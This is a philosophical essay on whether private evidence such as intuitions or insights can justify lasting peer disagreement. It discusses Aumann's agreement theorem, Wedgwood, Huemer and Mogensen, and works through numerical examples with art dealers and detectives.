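Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, proved that such an exchange always ends in agreement if each person has only finitely many possible pieces of information. They also showed how to construct cases in which two people repeat the same conflicting credences for any number of rounds before they suddenly agree. The two can settle on a different figure from the one they would have reached by sharing the evidence itself, but Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that this is rare. A LessWrong review of the paper gives the example of two people who each roll a die in private and consider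 whether their numbers match. Each puts the probability at 1/6 whatever they rolled, so exchanging credences tells them nothing, even if both rolled a six.

This matters for private evidence because a person who cannot share an insight can still state a credence. Aaronson points out in *The Complexity of Agreement* that the theorem holds even if neither person has any idea what sort of evidence the other has. Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, in a passage that Econlib quotes, call someone's opinion "a powerful summary of everything that person knows". So van Inwagen's inability to put his insight into words does not by itself explain why he and Lewis went on disagreeing.

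Few people in an argument expect their reply to bring the other side, on average, to their own estimate. Aaronson imagines that Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5%, and Alice replies that she thinks it is 90%. If they meet Aumann's conditions, Alice should expect her reply to raise Bob's credence to 90% on average, because she should expect her own estimate to stay at 90%, on average, after learning any further evidence he has.

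People can agree, or nearly agree, without common knowledge. Common knowledge is a lot to ask, since each person must know that the other knows, and so on without end. The forum post *Contra Common Knowledge* argues that nobody ever has it in the real world. Koessler (2000), in *Common knowledge and consensus with noisy communication*, proved that people cannot reach it through private messages that sometimes get lost, but that they may still come to agree. Pacuit and Yang (2025), in *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures*, describe a version of the theorem that replaces certainty with a high credence. If both people are at least 95% sure what the two credences are, at least 95% sure that both of them are this sure, and so on, then their credences differ by at most 5 percentage points.

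Different starting credences are a more serious difficulty. Aumann cites the economist John Harsanyi, who argued that people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for different credences. Aaronson asks what caused the difference. If it was a teacher or a choice of career, that influence counts as part of a person's evidence, and the two had the same starting credence before it. If it was something in their genes, it is hard to see why either should trust their own starting credence. This argument is a problem for anyone who appeals to a different starting point, but it does not show that everyone starts from the same one. If van Inwagen and Lewis started from different credences, they could still disagree after their private evidence cancelled exactly.

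### Misreading one's own evidence

Aumann also suggests that people who respect each other may still disagree because each thinks the other has made a mistake in working out a credence. He means systematic biases, including a tendency to disregard unwelcome information. Ann is as capable as Ben of misreading evidence, so she can't account for such mistakes just by giving his report less weight, as she could with the bad telephone line, which affected only what she heard from him.

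Suppose the line is now clear, but each expert has sent his client a handwritten note, and each dealer has a 10% chance of misreading their own. Ben's report is again worth 2.8 to Ann, since he may have misread his note. Her own note is also worth only 2.8 to her, since she may have misread it. The two cancel exactly, and both dealers should return to 50%. Ann would end at 58% only if she allowed for Ben's misreadings and forgot about her own.

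Even if Ann has better grounds for trusting her reading than Ben has for trusting his, perhaps because she did in fact read her note correctly, she still needs a symmetry-breaker, such as a record of Ben's misreading more notes than she does. Kelly uses a comparison between two thermometers to suggest that better grounds of a similar kind are enough. If you have better reason to think that your thermometer works than I have to think that mine does, he argues, you have a basis for favouring what yours reads. Cohen replies that this doesn't follow, because you may know nothing about my thermometer and so have no reason to think that yours works better.

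After so many years of discussion, van Inwagen was unlikely to have misunderstood Lewis. If he gave Lewis's insight less weight because Lewis might have misjudged the arguments, he had to give his own less weight for the same reason.

### Three people against one

Suppose now that three dealers think the painting is genuine and one thinks it is a fake. All four start at 50%, and each relies on an expert who is right 80% of the time. If they consulted four different experts whose errors are independent, each favourable verdict multiplies the odds that the painting is genuine by 4, and the unfavourable one divides them by 4. The odds are then 4 × 4 × 4 ÷ 4 = 16 to 1, so all four dealers should end at 94%.

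If the three dealers consulted the same expert, they share one verdict, which counts only once, with a ratio of 4. The verdict of the fourth dealer's expert cancels it, so all four dealers should return to 50%, even though three of them were on one side.

Often nobody knows which situation they are in. In an example from the LessWrong review of *We Can't Disagree Forever*, a coin is equally likely to favour heads or tails, and it lands on its favoured side 90% of the time. Someone tosses it twice. Two people each see one toss, chosen at random, and both see heads, so each is 90% confident that the coin favours heads. If they saw different tosses, their combined evidence would take them to 99%, but if they saw the same one, they should stay at 90%. Since neither knows which toss the other saw, they end at about 94%.

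The same reasoning applies to the dealers. Suppose there is an even chance that the three consulted one expert or three. The right credence is then 61%, which is lower than 72%, the midpoint between 50% and 94%. Three separate experts would quite often have disagreed, whereas three dealers who consulted the same expert were bound to give the same report. Their agreement is therefore some evidence that they had only one source.

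In Kelly's example, a mathematician has found a genuine proof of a famous conjecture. She shows it to her colleagues one at a time and makes sure none of them influences another. Each says the proof is unsound. Kelly thinks she should no longer be practically certain of the conjecture, even though her proof is correct. If the others had merely repeated the first colleague's verdict, she would have had much less reason to doubt the conjecture.

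## Having evidence and knowing that someone else has it

When the art dealers compared their experts' verdicts, Ann had reason to favour her own expert only while the telephone line was bad. On a clear line, she learned as much from Ben's report as she would have by asking his expert herself. Several philosophers think seemings are different, because having one puts a person in a position that nobody else can reach from a report, however honest and clear. If they are right, private evidence has a *first-person advantage*, which is extra weight for the person who has it because they can inspect it themselves. That would threaten Feldman's premise 4, that it makes no difference whose evidence it is.

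### Forming a belief directly on an intuition

Ralph Wedgwood defends this idea in "The Moral Evil Demons", a chapter of the Feldman and Warfield volume. He writes about moral intuitions, or seemings about moral questions. Suppose it strikes Nora as wrong to read her teenage son's diary. Her brother Sam has considered the same question, and reading the diary strikes him as perfectly all right.

Nora's intuition directly inclines her to believe that reading the diary is wrong. She doesn't have to notice the intuition or ask whether her intuitions are any good, because she is thinking about the diary. Sam's intuition can't affect her in that way, because she first has to find out that he has it. That gives her a belief about Sam, and she may or may not draw a conclusion about diaries from it. Believing that reading the diary seems all right to Sam does not make it start to seem all right to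 her.

Wedgwood combines this with internalism, the assumption that whatever makes it rational for Nora to change a belief must be able to guide her directly, which only her own mental states can do. Sam's intuition can influence her only through her belief about it. Wedgwood finds it implausible that such a belief plays the same role in her thinking as an intuition, because the two are such different mental states. He concludes that Nora may rely on her own intuition without first having evidence that it is reliable, but needs such evidence before relying on Sam's.

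Michael Bergmann makes the same point about insights, in a passage that Andreas Mogensen (2017) quotes in *Disagreements in moral intuition as defeaters*. When two people report their apparent insights to each other, each gains only a belief about what the other finds obvious, not the insight itself. In *Rational disagreement after full disclosure*, Bergmann (2009) argues that two people of about equal intellectual virtue can both be rational in continuing to disagree after telling each other all the relevant evidence they can think of, even while each thinks the other may well be rational too.

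Wedgwood grants that an intuition is no more reliable for being his, and he calls the idea that people should give their own evidence a greater weight "a travesty of my view". He agrees that it would be absurd for Nora to reason that she is probably right because she is Nora. He defends her reasoning that reading the diary is probably wrong, that Sam thinks it isn't, and that Sam is therefore probably mistaken. This reasoning starts from a claim about the diary and makes no claim about Nora. Wedgwood can therefore agree with Feldman that "it's mine" is no reason to rank one insight above another, but he denies that Nora has to begin by comparing the two intuitions and looking for a reason to prefer one.

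The woman at the window in Feldman's example could reason the same way. She might think that the dean is on the quad and her colleague sees nobody there, so he is missing something. Few people would accept this reasoning, and Wedgwood doesn't have to. On his view, how a person should respond to disagreement depends on everything else she believes, and the woman has excellent reasons to think that her colleague's eyes are as good as hers. Whether Nora may stand firm depends on whether she has comparable reasons to trust Sam about diaries.

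### What Nora expected Sam to say

Before Sam speaks, Nora already has some idea of how likely he is to be right if he says one thing or the other. According to Wedgwood, she should respond to his answer accordingly, with no special rule for disagreements. If Sam has always persuaded her in their earlier arguments about such questions, she should trust his intuition over her own. In other cases, she should become somewhat less confident without adopting his view.

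Suppose Nora is 90% sure that reading the diary is wrong, and she thinks there is an 85% chance that Sam will get the question right. The 85% is the sum of an 82% chance that it is wrong and Sam says so and a 3% chance that it is all right and Sam says so. She also allows an 8% chance that it is wrong and Sam calls it all right. If he does call it all right, only the 3% and 8% cases remain possible. The chance that he is right is then 3 in 11, or 27%, and Nora's credence that reading the diary is wrong falls from 90% to 73%.

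Nora began by thinking Sam almost as likely as herself to be right, and she ends by thinking him probably wrong. This is consistent, because her initial confidence in him rested mainly on her expectation that he would agree with her. Wedgwood uses this kind of case to argue that much depends on what "peer" means. Nora may stop regarding Sam as a peer when she hears his answer, he says, if a peer is someone she thought just as likely as herself to be right before she heard it, but not if a peer is someone she would think just as likely to be right *supposing that they disagreed*.

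Nora has less room to stay confident than Wedgwood suggests. When two people agree on a yes-or-no question, they are both right or both wrong, so one can be more likely to be right overall only by being right more often when they disagree. If Nora had already formed her view and had given Sam the same 90% chance of being right as herself, she would have had to think that they were equally likely to be right if they disagreed. Learning that he disagreed would then have lowered her confidence to 50%. Wedgwood's reasoning works only if she had rated Sam slightly lower than herself, or had rated them both before she considered the question.

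Schafer (2015), in *How Common is Peer Disagreement?*, also argues that much of the dispute is about whom one should treat as a peer. Defending a belief by citing private evidence may change the subject. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* to a discussion of disagreement warns that people who do this may turn their opponents into merely apparent peers. De Cruz thinks van Inwagen does this to Lewis if he claims an insight that Lewis lacks.

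### Huemer's rule that others must earn trust

Michael Huemer goes further than Wedgwood in *Epistemological Egoism and Agent-Centered Norms*, a restatement of a chapter he published in 2011. He starts with ethics, where most people think it is usually wrong to kill an innocent person, even to stop two other people from killing innocents. Such a rule is *agent-centred*, because it tells people to treat their own actions differently from other people's. Huemer thinks that some rules about belief are agent-centred too.

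Huemer contrasts two positions. On the agent-neutral position, if having an intuition would give Nora some justification for a belief, then knowing for certain that someone else has that intuition gives her just as much. On the agent-centred position, knowing that someone else has it sometimes gives her less justification, or none. Huemer stipulates that Nora does not suspect the other person of lying and has no more reason to doubt that person's reliability than her own, so the contrast does not depend on the report being unreliable.

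Huemer thinks that the way things appear to Nora is the only ultimate source of justification for her beliefs, and that something appearing true to Sam does not in itself give her any reason to believe it. He argues for this difference with a regress. If Nora needed evidence that her appearances were reliable before she could trust them, she would have to rely on other appearances of hers to gather it, and she could never begin. On his view, she therefore starts by trusting her own appearances, while Sam has to earn her trust.

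The regress shows that Nora must trust some of her own appearances before she has checked them. It doesn't follow that she must check Sam's before giving them any weight. She does need her own hearing and memory to learn what he thinks, but once she has learned it, she can trust his intuition unchecked, as she trusts her own, without starting a regress. Huemer needs a further reason for her to withhold that trust.

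Huemer gives the first-person advantage a fundamental role, but he expects it to make little difference to most real disagreements. Everyone has plenty of evidence that when another person seems to see a squirrel, there is usually a squirrel, and he thinks people have similar evidence about one another's judgment on many subjects. Two people could in principle each know that the other is justified and still disagree. Huemer considers whether philosophical intuitions might produce such cases, but he doubts that this happens often. He thinks people more commonly have good reason to trust others and refuse to because they are emotionally attached to what they already believe.

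### Equal evidence and equal permission

People who call a disagreement symmetrical may mean that the evidence supports both answers equally, or that both people have the same permission, so that whatever one may do, the other may do too. The second claim does not imply the first. If two children fall into a river, each child's father may rescue his own child first. The fathers have the same permission, but that does not mean either of them should be undecided about which way to swim.

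Feldman's argument is about balanced evidence, whereas Wedgwood gives Nora and Sam equal permission to keep their beliefs. Nora may still think that reading the diary is wrong, Sam may still think that it isn't, and each may regard the other as rational but mistaken. If Sam makes the *mirror-image claim* that he too has an intuition he cannot pass on, Nora can fully agree and keep her belief.

This answers Sam if he was accusing Nora of claiming a privilege that she denied to him, because she now allows him the same privilege. But Sam may have meant that she has no better reason to think herself right than he has to think himself right. Sam could repeat word for word any reply to this that Nora drew from Wedgwood's view, so anyone who holds that view accepts the mirror-image claim without answering it.

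In *Persistent disagreement*, Catherine Elgin raises a related worry about Kelly's work. On the view she discusses, if Jack and Jill disagree despite having the same evidence, each should conclude that the other has reasoned badly. But nobody can tell which of them is rational without first settling who is right, so Elgin infers that the rationality of a belief cannot be a reason to think it true. Similarly, if Wedgwood is right that Nora and Sam are both rational, Nora cannot conclude from her own rationality that her belief is the true one.

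Suppose there are 100 pairs of people like Nora and Sam, each pair split over a different yes-or-no question, and all 200 people keep a credence of 80% in their own answer. Exactly one person in each pair is right, so only half of the 200 are right. Someone who knew only that she was one of the 200 should put the chance that she was right at 50%. Nora also knows that she has an intuition, but this doesn't help her work out whether she is right, because the 100 people who are wrong have intuitions too.

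A defender of Wedgwood can say that this confuses rationality with accuracy. Wedgwood stresses that false beliefs can be perfectly rational, and a person deciding about a diary is not choosing a policy for 200 people. This is a fair defence of Nora against the charge of irrationality, but it helps her less if she wants to know whether to read the diary. The fathers at the river can follow the same rule and both succeed, because they want different things. Nora and Sam both want the correct answer to the same question, and they cannot both be right. Huemer mentions this difference as an objection to comparing agent-centred rules of belief with egoism in ethics: what is good for one person may not be good for another, but the truth is the same for everyone.

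One response to the mirror-image claim is to argue that the two sides' evidence is not equal. The philosopher John Pittard does this for *rational insight*, which means seeing that a claim is true or that the reasoning for it is sound, as people do with a simple proof. According to *Some Reluctant Skepticism about Rational Insight*, a response to his work, Pittard thinks that someone with even moderate insight may be substantially partial to their own view. He does not extend this to eyesight or to dim insight, where he thinks the other side's similar evidence may offset one's own, so he could agree with Feldman about the dean. The response questions how far insight can justify such partiality in religious disagreements, where people have to take seriously that they may be misdescribing their insight or have none. Van Inwagen faces that possibility too, since Lewis's conviction presumably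 felt like insight to Lewis.

### Mogensen's Parity of Trust

The most direct objection to the first-person advantage is that people who trust their own intuitions must give other people's intuitions the same trust. Allan Gibbard argued in 1990 that nobody can think without trusting their own mind to some extent, and that this commits them to trusting other minds. One of his reasons was that people acquire many of their beliefs in childhood by believing what they are told. Wedgwood replies that adults may keep these beliefs without remaining so credulous.

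Richard Foley later argued, similarly, that anyone who trusts their own mind should also trust other people's, because minds resemble one another and people get their basic concepts from one another. But Mogensen observes that this gives Nora little reason to give way to Sam. If she trusts him because his mind resembles hers, their disagreement is evidence that it resembles hers less than she thought.

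Mogensen therefore does not rely on evidence of resemblance. He defends a principle he calls Parity of Trust. Under this principle, if one person knows that another has the intuition that some moral claim is true, the first person has as strong a justification for believing the claim, other things being equal, as if they had the intuition themselves. The justification is *prima facie*, meaning that further information can remove it.

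He derives the Concessive Principle from this. If Nora believes something because of a moral intuition and knows that Sam believes the contrary because of an opposite intuition, she has a defeater for her belief. She may still keep it if she has another argument for it or a reason to think Sam is more likely to be mistaken. In what Mogensen calls a brute conflict of intuition, she has neither. Sam has not overlooked a fact or reasoned carelessly, and the question is so basic that she can say only that her answer strikes her as correct. She should then suspend judgment.

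This fills a gap in Feldman's argument, at least for moral questions. Feldman did not prove that two pieces of private evidence count equally when nobody has grounds for ranking them. According to Parity of Trust, they do, because each starts with the same unearned trust. Mogensen doesn't require that Nora and Sam be peers in the strict sense or have equally good records. People in a brute conflict do not have the same evidence, since each has an intuition that the other lacks. Mogensen therefore thinks someone could accept his conclusion while holding either the conciliatory or the steadfast view of peer disagreement.

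This conclusion is demanding, and not everyone who discusses it accepts it. In *Moral Intuitionism and Disagreement*, Besong argues against the common theory that a moral seeming justifies a belief purely because of how it feels. If the theory were true, he says, ordinary moral disagreements between people with equally compelling feelings would seriously undermine moral knowledge. Mogensen admits that his principle would probably require people to change how they treat one another's intuitions. Wedgwood defends his view by pointing out that people often stand firm without feeling irrational, but this is weak support, because people who were merely attached to their opinions would do the same.

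### An intuition that changes within minutes

Mogensen takes Wedgwood to be his most serious opponent because Wedgwood claims only that having an intuition differs from having evidence of one, not that it matters whose intuition it is. On this view, if Nora could somehow base a belief directly on Sam's intuition, she would be entitled to do so. Her own past and future intuitions have no special standing for her, because she doesn't have them now and can only remember or expect them.

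Wedgwood accepts what his view implies about past and future intuitions, but Mogensen thinks this implication refutes the view. He imagines reading Judith Jarvis Thomson's Loop Case, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless you turn it on to a side track. The side track loops back towards the five, but the trolley would first hit and kill one person, whose body would stop it. Mogensen thinks carefully, and turning the trolley strikes him as permissible. He goes out for a cigarette and forgets about the case. When he returns, he reads it again with equal care, and now turning the trolley strikes him as impermissible. He remembers that he had the opposite intuition a few minutes ago.

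Suppose someone has an intuition that conflicts with one he remembers having earlier. It seems plain that he should suspend judgment. Yet on Wedgwood's view, only his present intuition directly supports a belief, and his memory of the earlier one gives no support unless he has an independent reason to think it reliable. Without such a reason, he may side with whichever intuition he has now.

Mogensen considers two ways Wedgwood might avoid this result. Wedgwood could say that people have independent reasons to trust their past intuitions. Mogensen replies that we can imagine such reasons, but our verdict about the case doesn't seem to depend on them. Or Wedgwood could say that the change of mind is itself a sign of unreliability, since at most one of the two intuitions is correct. But the same is true of Nora's intuition and Sam's, so this reasoning would require Nora to suspend judgment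 as well. If Wedgwood answers that Mogensen's two intuitions, unlike Nora's and Sam's, came from a single method, then the change should cast doubt on everything that method produces, including Mogensen's intuitions about other trolley cases, yet it seems to cast doubt only on his intuition about the Loop Case.

Mogensen concludes that people should give equal default trust to all their own moral intuitions, whether past, present or future, unless there is a reason to treat one differently.

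Wedgwood gives an example on the other side. Suppose he learns that he will one day have the intuition that it is admirably tough-minded of the police to torture people they suspect of serious crimes. He would conclude that his moral judgment was going to deteriorate, rather than split the difference with his future self. He thinks the content of the future intuition alone would make this conclusion reasonable.

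Mogensen agrees that Wedgwood should stand firm, but for another reason. Wedgwood's present and future selves cannot both be right about torture, so one of them must have gone badly wrong. Wedgwood knows a good deal about his present state of mind and can rule out some obvious sources of bias in it, but he knows nothing about what will happen to him before he comes to admire torture. He can therefore suspect that his future self is the one in error without assuming that torture is wrong. In the Loop Case, by contrast, Mogensen knows both states of mind well, and he did nothing between them except smoke a cigarette.

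A case in Adam Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement* fits this explanation. Bob expects that by midnight he will be drunk and certain that he can drive perfectly. He has no reason to defer to that opinion now, because he knows that alcohol will have caused it. The torture case is harder to explain this way, since nobody has told Wedgwood about a drink or a head injury. Mogensen has to infer a likely fault only from the fact that Wedgwood knows less about his future self. Mogensen might have to say the same if the future intuition were that torture is wrong and the present one were that it is admirable. Many readers will feel, as Wedgwood did, that the content of the intuition matters too.

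### The divided brain and the gullible listener

Someone could accept that Nora should trust her own intuitions at all times but deny that she should trust Sam's, because his are not hers. To answer this objection, Mogensen borrows a thought experiment from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Surgeons divide a dying man's brain and transplant each half into the body of a different brother. Two people wake up, each with the man's memories and character. Mogensen assumes, for the sake of argument, a theory of personal identity on which a person survives if exactly one later person continues his mental life. On this theory, neither patient is the original man because there are two of them, but if one transplant had failed, the other patient would have been him.

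In Mogensen's version, you are about to have this operation. You know that at least one transplant will succeed, and that when this patient later considers the Loop Case, turning the trolley will strike him as permissible. You don't know whether the other will succeed. If it matters whether an intuition is your own, then learning that only one transplant will succeed gives you a reason to think that turning the trolley is permissible. Learning that both will succeed takes this reason away, even if you expect both patients to have the same intuition. Mogensen finds this bizarre, because the success of an operation in the next room has no bearing on whether someone may turn a trolley.

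A natural response is that psychological connection matters instead of identity. Parfit called this connection Relation R and thought it gives people their special reason to care about their own futures. It consists of links between earlier and later states of mind, such as memory, and it comes in degrees. On this proposal, Nora should trust an intuition to the extent that she has reason to think the person who has it is psychologically connected to her.

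Mogensen's reply depends on what counts as a link. Parfit considered requiring that an earlier experience cause a later memory of it in the normal way. Mogensen rejects this requirement because other minds, including artificial ones, might remember quite differently from humans. If any reliable cause is enough, then believing what someone tells you also creates a link, because talking reliably passes beliefs from one person to another.

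Mogensen then describes a gullible listener who hears a speaker make a series of assertions that report her intuitions. The listener has no good reason to believe any of them, but believes them anyway. Each time he accepts one, he becomes a little more connected to the speaker, and so gains a little more justification for trusting her next intuition. If he did this often enough, trusting her would eventually become reasonable. Mogensen grants that the effect would be very small in any realistic case, but objects that no amount of repetition should turn an irrational way of forming beliefs into a rational one.

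Mogensen sees no other relation that could justify Nora in trusting herself more than Sam, so he concludes that she must trust him as much as she trusts herself. This part of the argument is less secure than the divided-brain case. A defender of psychological connection could refuse to count links formed by believing things without good reason, and the listener would then gain nothing from his gullibility. Mogensen would have to show that this restriction is arbitrary.

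### Where Wedgwood's defenders can resist

Wedgwood's defenders can do best by resisting the conclusion that Mogensen draws from the Loop Case. They do not need to dispute the cases about brains or gullible listeners, because those cases are a problem for people who trust all their own intuitions, past and future, but not other people's, and Wedgwood never gives past intuitions that trust.

They can agree that Mogensen should suspend judgment about the trolley and explain this by what he knows about himself. He read the case with equal care both times, only minutes apart. A referee suggested that his mind might have kept working on the puzzle during the break, and Mogensen replied by stipulating that he knows it did not. So he has good grounds for thinking that the earlier intuition was as reliable as the later one. These are the kind of independent grounds Wedgwood asks for.

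The doubt also does not have to spread to every trolley case. A bathroom scale may flicker between 70 and 71 kilograms for one member of a family and give steady, correct readings for the others. The flicker is a reason to distrust the scale's reading for that one person. Similarly, a person's moral judgment may be generally good but unstable on a particularly close question.

Mogensen could answer that Nora and Sam's disagreement is a flicker too, which shows that human minds are unreliable about diaries. But that assumes Sam's mind is relevantly like Nora's, or at least as good. She very probably has evidence that it is, since they grew up together and agree about most moral questions. If so, she should take his intuition seriously because she has reason to trust him, as Wedgwood and Huemer require. Mogensen's principle differs most from theirs when Nora meets a stranger and knows nothing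 about his moral judgment. Mogensen would have her give the stranger's intuition as much weight as her own, whereas Huemer would have her give it none until she has learned something about him.

Mogensen doubts that earned trust is enough. If Nora trusts Sam because he has usually agreed with her, their disagreement gives her a reason to trust him less. She might also treat the disputed question as a special case. Mogensen imagines two people who agree about everything in ethics except whether consensual incest is wrong. Each might say that the other's excellent record on other questions does not help predict who is right about this one.

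Neither difficulty gives Nora much of an advantage. One disagreement after years of agreement should lower her opinion of Sam only a little, unless his answer is outrageous. And if a good record on other questions is no guide to the disputed one, her own good record is no guide either. She can still say that she needs no record to rely on her intuition. But she now has a specific reason for doubt, because she is one of a group of equally good judges who are split on this question.

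Klemens Kappel and Frederik Andersen give a reason for doubt that does not assume Parity of Trust. In a 2019 paper (abstract on PhilArchive), they treat a moral disagreement as evidence for each side that it has made a mistake in its thinking. This fits brute conflicts less well than disputes in which people have reasoned their way to a conclusion, because an intuition does not come from explicit reasoning that Nora could check for a mistake.

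Mogensen argues only about moral intuitions and leaves open whether his conclusions extend further. He is much less inclined to say that people should suspend judgment when they disagree about what is funny or disgusting. One reason for keeping to morality is that some philosophers, such as Alison Hills, think that other people's word counts for less on moral questions than on other questions, and a general argument would not have answered them.

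Van Inwagen's insight about free will is not a moral intuition, so Parity of Trust does not cover it. But the Loop Case has a close parallel. A philosopher who found it obvious before lunch that determinism rules out free will, and obvious after lunch that it doesn't, should be just as unsure what to think. Wedgwood's defenders could explain that as they explain the trolley case, by pointing to what the philosopher knows about his own mind. To use the same defence against Lewis, van Inwagen would have to say that he had no comparable grounds for trusting Lewis's judgment about free will, which would be hard to maintain because he knew Lewis's thinking so well.

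## When one side's private evidence may be stronger

Feldman tells his two detectives to suspend judgment "if things are on a par", meaning if the evidence against Righty is as good as the evidence against Lefty. Whitaker calls this a very large "if". A detective who hasn't seen her colleague's evidence knows only that it was enough to convince him. She has no reason to think it worse than her own, but she also has no reason to think it better or equally good.

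Whitaker thinks Feldman blurs the difference between having evidence and knowing that it exists. The detective knows only that her colleague's evidence exists, and Whitaker thinks she would have to be acquainted with it before she could rate it equal to hers. He says it would be irrational for her to give it equal weight anyway, because nothing she has supports that decision. He allows that a peer's claim to private evidence may count for something, but he thinks people start with a presumption in favour of their own seemings, which a peer's report usually does not overcome.

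### What unseen evidence is worth

Whitaker is right that the detective cannot be sure the two sides' evidence is equally strong, but that doesn't justify treating her colleague's evidence as weaker. If she ignores it, she is in effect assuming that it is no better than a coin toss, and she has no grounds for that assumption either.

In *Veiled Disagreement* (2014), Robert Pasnau avoids the difficulty by asking about expected reliability instead of known reliability. A person considers how likely each degree of reliability is, for her opponent and for herself, and takes an average for each of them, weighted by likelihood. Peer disagreement can then be a problem for her even if she doesn't know that the two of them are exactly equal, as long as she has no good reason to think herself more or less reliable.

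Nathan King reaches a similar view in *Disagreement: What's the Problem? or A Good Peer is Hard to Find* (2012). He argues that people who disagree about complicated matters hardly ever have the same evidence and equal skill, and hardly ever have good reason to think they do. He still thinks disagreement can be a problem, because a person who can't tell whose evidence is better needs some reason to think hers is before she can keep her belief. Whitaker, by contrast, lets her keep it until she has a reason to think that her peer's evidence is at least as good.

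### Good and poor informants

Suppose the two detectives, Maya and Paul, each have a confidential informant. Half of all informants are good and name the right man 90% of the time, while the other half are poor and name him only 60% of the time. Each detective knows from past cases which kind of informant they have, but the rules forbid them to discuss which kind it is. The informants' errors are independent, as those of the art dealers' experts were. Both detectives start out giving Lefty and Righty a 50% chance each of being guilty. Maya's informant names Lefty, Paul's names Righty, and at first the detectives tell each other only the names.

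Maya doesn't know which kind of informant Paul has. Averaged over the two kinds, informants are right 75% of the time, so Paul's report is three times as likely if Righty is guilty as if Lefty is. What Maya should now think depends on her own informant:

- If her informant is good, her odds on Lefty were 9 to 1. Paul's report cuts them to 3 to 1, so she should be 75% confident that Lefty is guilty.
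- If her informant is poor, her odds on Lefty were only 1.5 to 1. Paul's report cuts them to 1 to 2, so her credence in Lefty's guilt should fall to 33%, and she should change sides.

Whitaker is partly right about this case. If Maya has a good informant, she would be wrong to drop to 50% just because Paul has private evidence too. But her informant's record entitles her to favour Lefty, without any presumption in favour of her own evidence. To check this, Pasnau suggests imagining a dispute from behind a veil of ignorance, where people know the facts about both sides but not which side is theirs. Someone behind the veil who knew that one detective's informant was good, and knew nothing about the other's, would also be 75% confident in the first detective's suspect. If Maya has a poor informant, she should give up her view in deference to Paul's evidence, even though she has never seen it,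 so a presumption in her own favour would lead her astray.

Now suppose both informants are good. Maya is 75% confident that Lefty did it, and Paul is 75% confident that Righty did. Each knows the other has private evidence, and both are reasonable. Feldman can accept this, because he allows people to favour their own evidence if they have a reason to rank it higher. Maya and Paul both have such a reason, since each knows their own informant is better than average.

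Their disagreement should not last. The next morning they tell each other whom they now suspect, and neither has changed sides. Paul would have switched to Lefty if his informant had been poor, so Maya can tell that his informant is good. Paul can tell the same about hers. The two likelihood ratios of 9 cancel, and both detectives return to 50%.

The table shows the credence each detective should have in the suspect they originally favoured, and how often each combination of informants occurs among pairs who disagree.

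| Informants | Share of disagreements | After exchanging names | After hearing whom the other now suspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both good | 12% | 75% and 75% | 50% and 50% |
| One good, one poor | 56% | 75% and 33% | 86% and 14% |
| Both poor | 32% | 33% and 33% | 50% and 50% |

When one informant is good and the other poor, the detectives eventually agree, with 86% confidence, on the man the good informant named. When both are poor, Maya and Paul first each switch to the other's suspect, and from this each learns that the other's informant is poor too. In every case they reach the same conclusion they would have reached if they had been free to discuss their informants.

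The strength of private evidence can therefore be a symmetry-breaker, but only until each side learns that the other has also held firm, knowing how strong its own evidence is. Van Inwagen and Lewis had known for years that neither was giving way. If each would have given way had his insight been weaker, each should have concluded that the other's insight was strong as well. If they would have held firm regardless, van Inwagen could infer nothing about the strength of Lewis's insight from Lewis's persistence, and his own persistence was no sign that his insight was strong.

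### Misjudging one's own evidence

All this assumes that the detectives know which kind of informant they have. Suppose instead that all the detectives with good informants think their informants are good, but so do half of those with poor ones. A third of the informants thought to be good are then poor, which lowers the accuracy of the whole group from 90% to 80%. So when Maya thinks her informant is good, she should start with odds of 4 to 1 that Lefty is guilty. Paul's disagreement cuts these to 4 to 3, which leaves her 57% confident instead of 75%.

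If every detective with a poor informant thinks the informant is good, then thinking so is no guide to whether it's true. Maya's odds start at 3 to 1, and Paul's disagreement immediately lowers her confidence to 50%. Detectives who don't realise this will all hold firm in every disagreement. Each may take the other's persistence as a sign of a good informant, but that inference is no longer sound, because detectives with poor informants hold firm too.

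Maya may be tempted to allow for Paul's overconfidence but not her own. Suppose half the detectives with poor informants are mistaken, as before, and Paul holds firm. Maya might put her own odds at 9 to 1 and his at only 4 to 1, which would leave her 69% confident in Lefty. Paul could do the same calculation and be 69% confident in Righty. The art dealer made the same mistake when she remembered that Ben might have misread his note but forgot that she might have misread hers.

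It is unclear how well people can judge their own evidence. Pasnau discusses a case modelled on one by Jennifer Lackey, in which Maureen and Tim, who both know Chicago well, disagree about which street a Thai restaurant is on. Each vividly remembers eating there many times. Lackey thinks Maureen may keep her view, partly because she knows things about herself that she doesn't know about Tim, such as whether she is joking or distracted. Pasnau agrees that such knowledge is sometimes decisive, but points out that Maureen would probably have heard if Tim were losing his mind, while she might be the last to know if she were losing hers. People also tend to exaggerate their own competence and rarely get honest feedback about it.

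### Van Inwagen's dilemma

Anyone who claims to have the stronger private evidence must consider how often they make that claim. Van Inwagen raises this problem against himself in the Feldman and Warfield volume. He disagrees with able philosophers about free will and every other substantive philosophical thesis he accepts. If a "neural quirk" gave him an insight Lewis lacked, he must apparently say something similar about all his other opponents, and he asks whether it is the same quirk each time.

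If the same quirk is responsible in every dispute, van Inwagen can no longer call it an accidental feature of his brain that leaves his opponents' minds as good as his, because it begins to look like general superiority. If each dispute involves a different quirk, then a great many lucky accidents have come together in him. He finds neither answer believable and thinks it more plausible that he and Lewis had the same evidence.

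The detectives face the same choice. If Maya always has good informants because she is better at recruiting them, Paul isn't her peer. If she is no better at it, she will have a good informant in only 40% of her disagreements with Paul, because they disagree less often when her informant is good. The chance that she has a good informant in ten disagreements in a row is then about 1 in 9,500. A detective who followed the rule would change sides in 60% of disagreements, so one who never changes sides is almost certainly overrating her informants.

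Some people might accept the coincidence. Whitaker says he once heard the philosopher Richard Swinburne remark, apparently in earnest, on how unlikely it was that he would start out with all the correct beliefs.

Whitaker's own reply is that nobody has to claim private evidence in every dispute. A person could reserve the claim for disputes in which she has done everything possible to share her evidence and understand her peer's, and it still really seems to her that she has assessed all the evidence correctly. People do all this so rarely that few would need to make the claim more than once or twice, and it would not be much of a coincidence for someone to have the stronger private evidence that seldom.

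This removes the coincidence, but it doesn't help van Inwagen choose between himself and Lewis. Lewis had been equally thorough, so by Whitaker's test he was just as entitled to claim an insight. Whitaker admits that his reply is not completely satisfying, and he suspects that van Inwagen hesitates mainly because his opponent is David Lewis. The more confident people are that someone is their peer, the less comfortable they feel explaining a disagreement by their own private evidence.

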